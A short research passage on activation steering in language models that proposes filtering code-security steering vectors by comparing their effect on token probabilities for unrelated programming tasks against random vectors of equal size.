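For most of their methods, Siu and colleagues also discard a vector before the main test if it changes the model's token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Code-steering experiments could use the same filter by measuring how much a security vector shifts token probabilities on programming tasks unrelated to security, and comparing that with the shift from random vectors of equal size. If the security vector shifts these probabilities much more than the random ones do, it probably represents something broader than security.
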